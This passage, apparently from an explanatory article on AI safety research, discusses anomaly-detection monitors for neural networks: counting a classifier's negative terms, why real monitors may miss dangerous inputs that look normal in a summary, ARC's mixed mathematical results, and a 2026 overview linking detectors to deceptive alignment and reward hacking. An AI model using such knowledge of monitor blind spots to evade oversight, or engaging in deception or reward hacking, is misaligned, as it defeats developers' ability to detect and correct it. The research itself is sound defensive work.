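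In the earlier classifier with 10,000 weak mechanisms, for example, about 5,000 terms are negative on an ordinary input, with a standard deviation of 50, and the classifier fails only when at least 5,500 are. A monitor could flag any input with fewer than 4,700 or more than 5,300 negative terms, and it would catch every failure, however rare and whatever its cause. If the terms are independent on ordinary inputs, the monitor would raise about two false alarms per billion queries.

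The monitor works because we know to count the negative terms. In a real network, it is much harder to say what counts as unusual. Ten thousand signs can form so many patterns that almost every input produces a new one, so a monitor that flagged every new pattern would flag nearly every input. A useful monitor has to rely on some summary of the pattern, and a dangerous input might look normal in that summary. Ordinary inputs can also vary too much for a monitor to be useful. If every pair of terms had a correlation of 0.01, the monitor that counts negative terms would flag about 55 per cent of all inputs.

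Christiano and colleagues' mathematical tests of the idea had mixed results. Their defence for decision trees, an anomaly detector, provably works on uniformly random inputs. The simple detector for logical formulas fails on Thomas Read's example, where every step looks ordinary even on the trigger.

OpenAI's activation probes also examine each case as it arises, but they detect patterns that somebody has chosen or trained them to find. An anomaly detector would have to detect a harmful mechanism that nobody had thought to look for. In ARC's 2026 overview, Michael Winer writes that a working detector would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its developers did not intend. But he says nobody has turned the idea into a "mathematically well-defined conjecture", "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Many of his colleagues remain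 optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models perform well.
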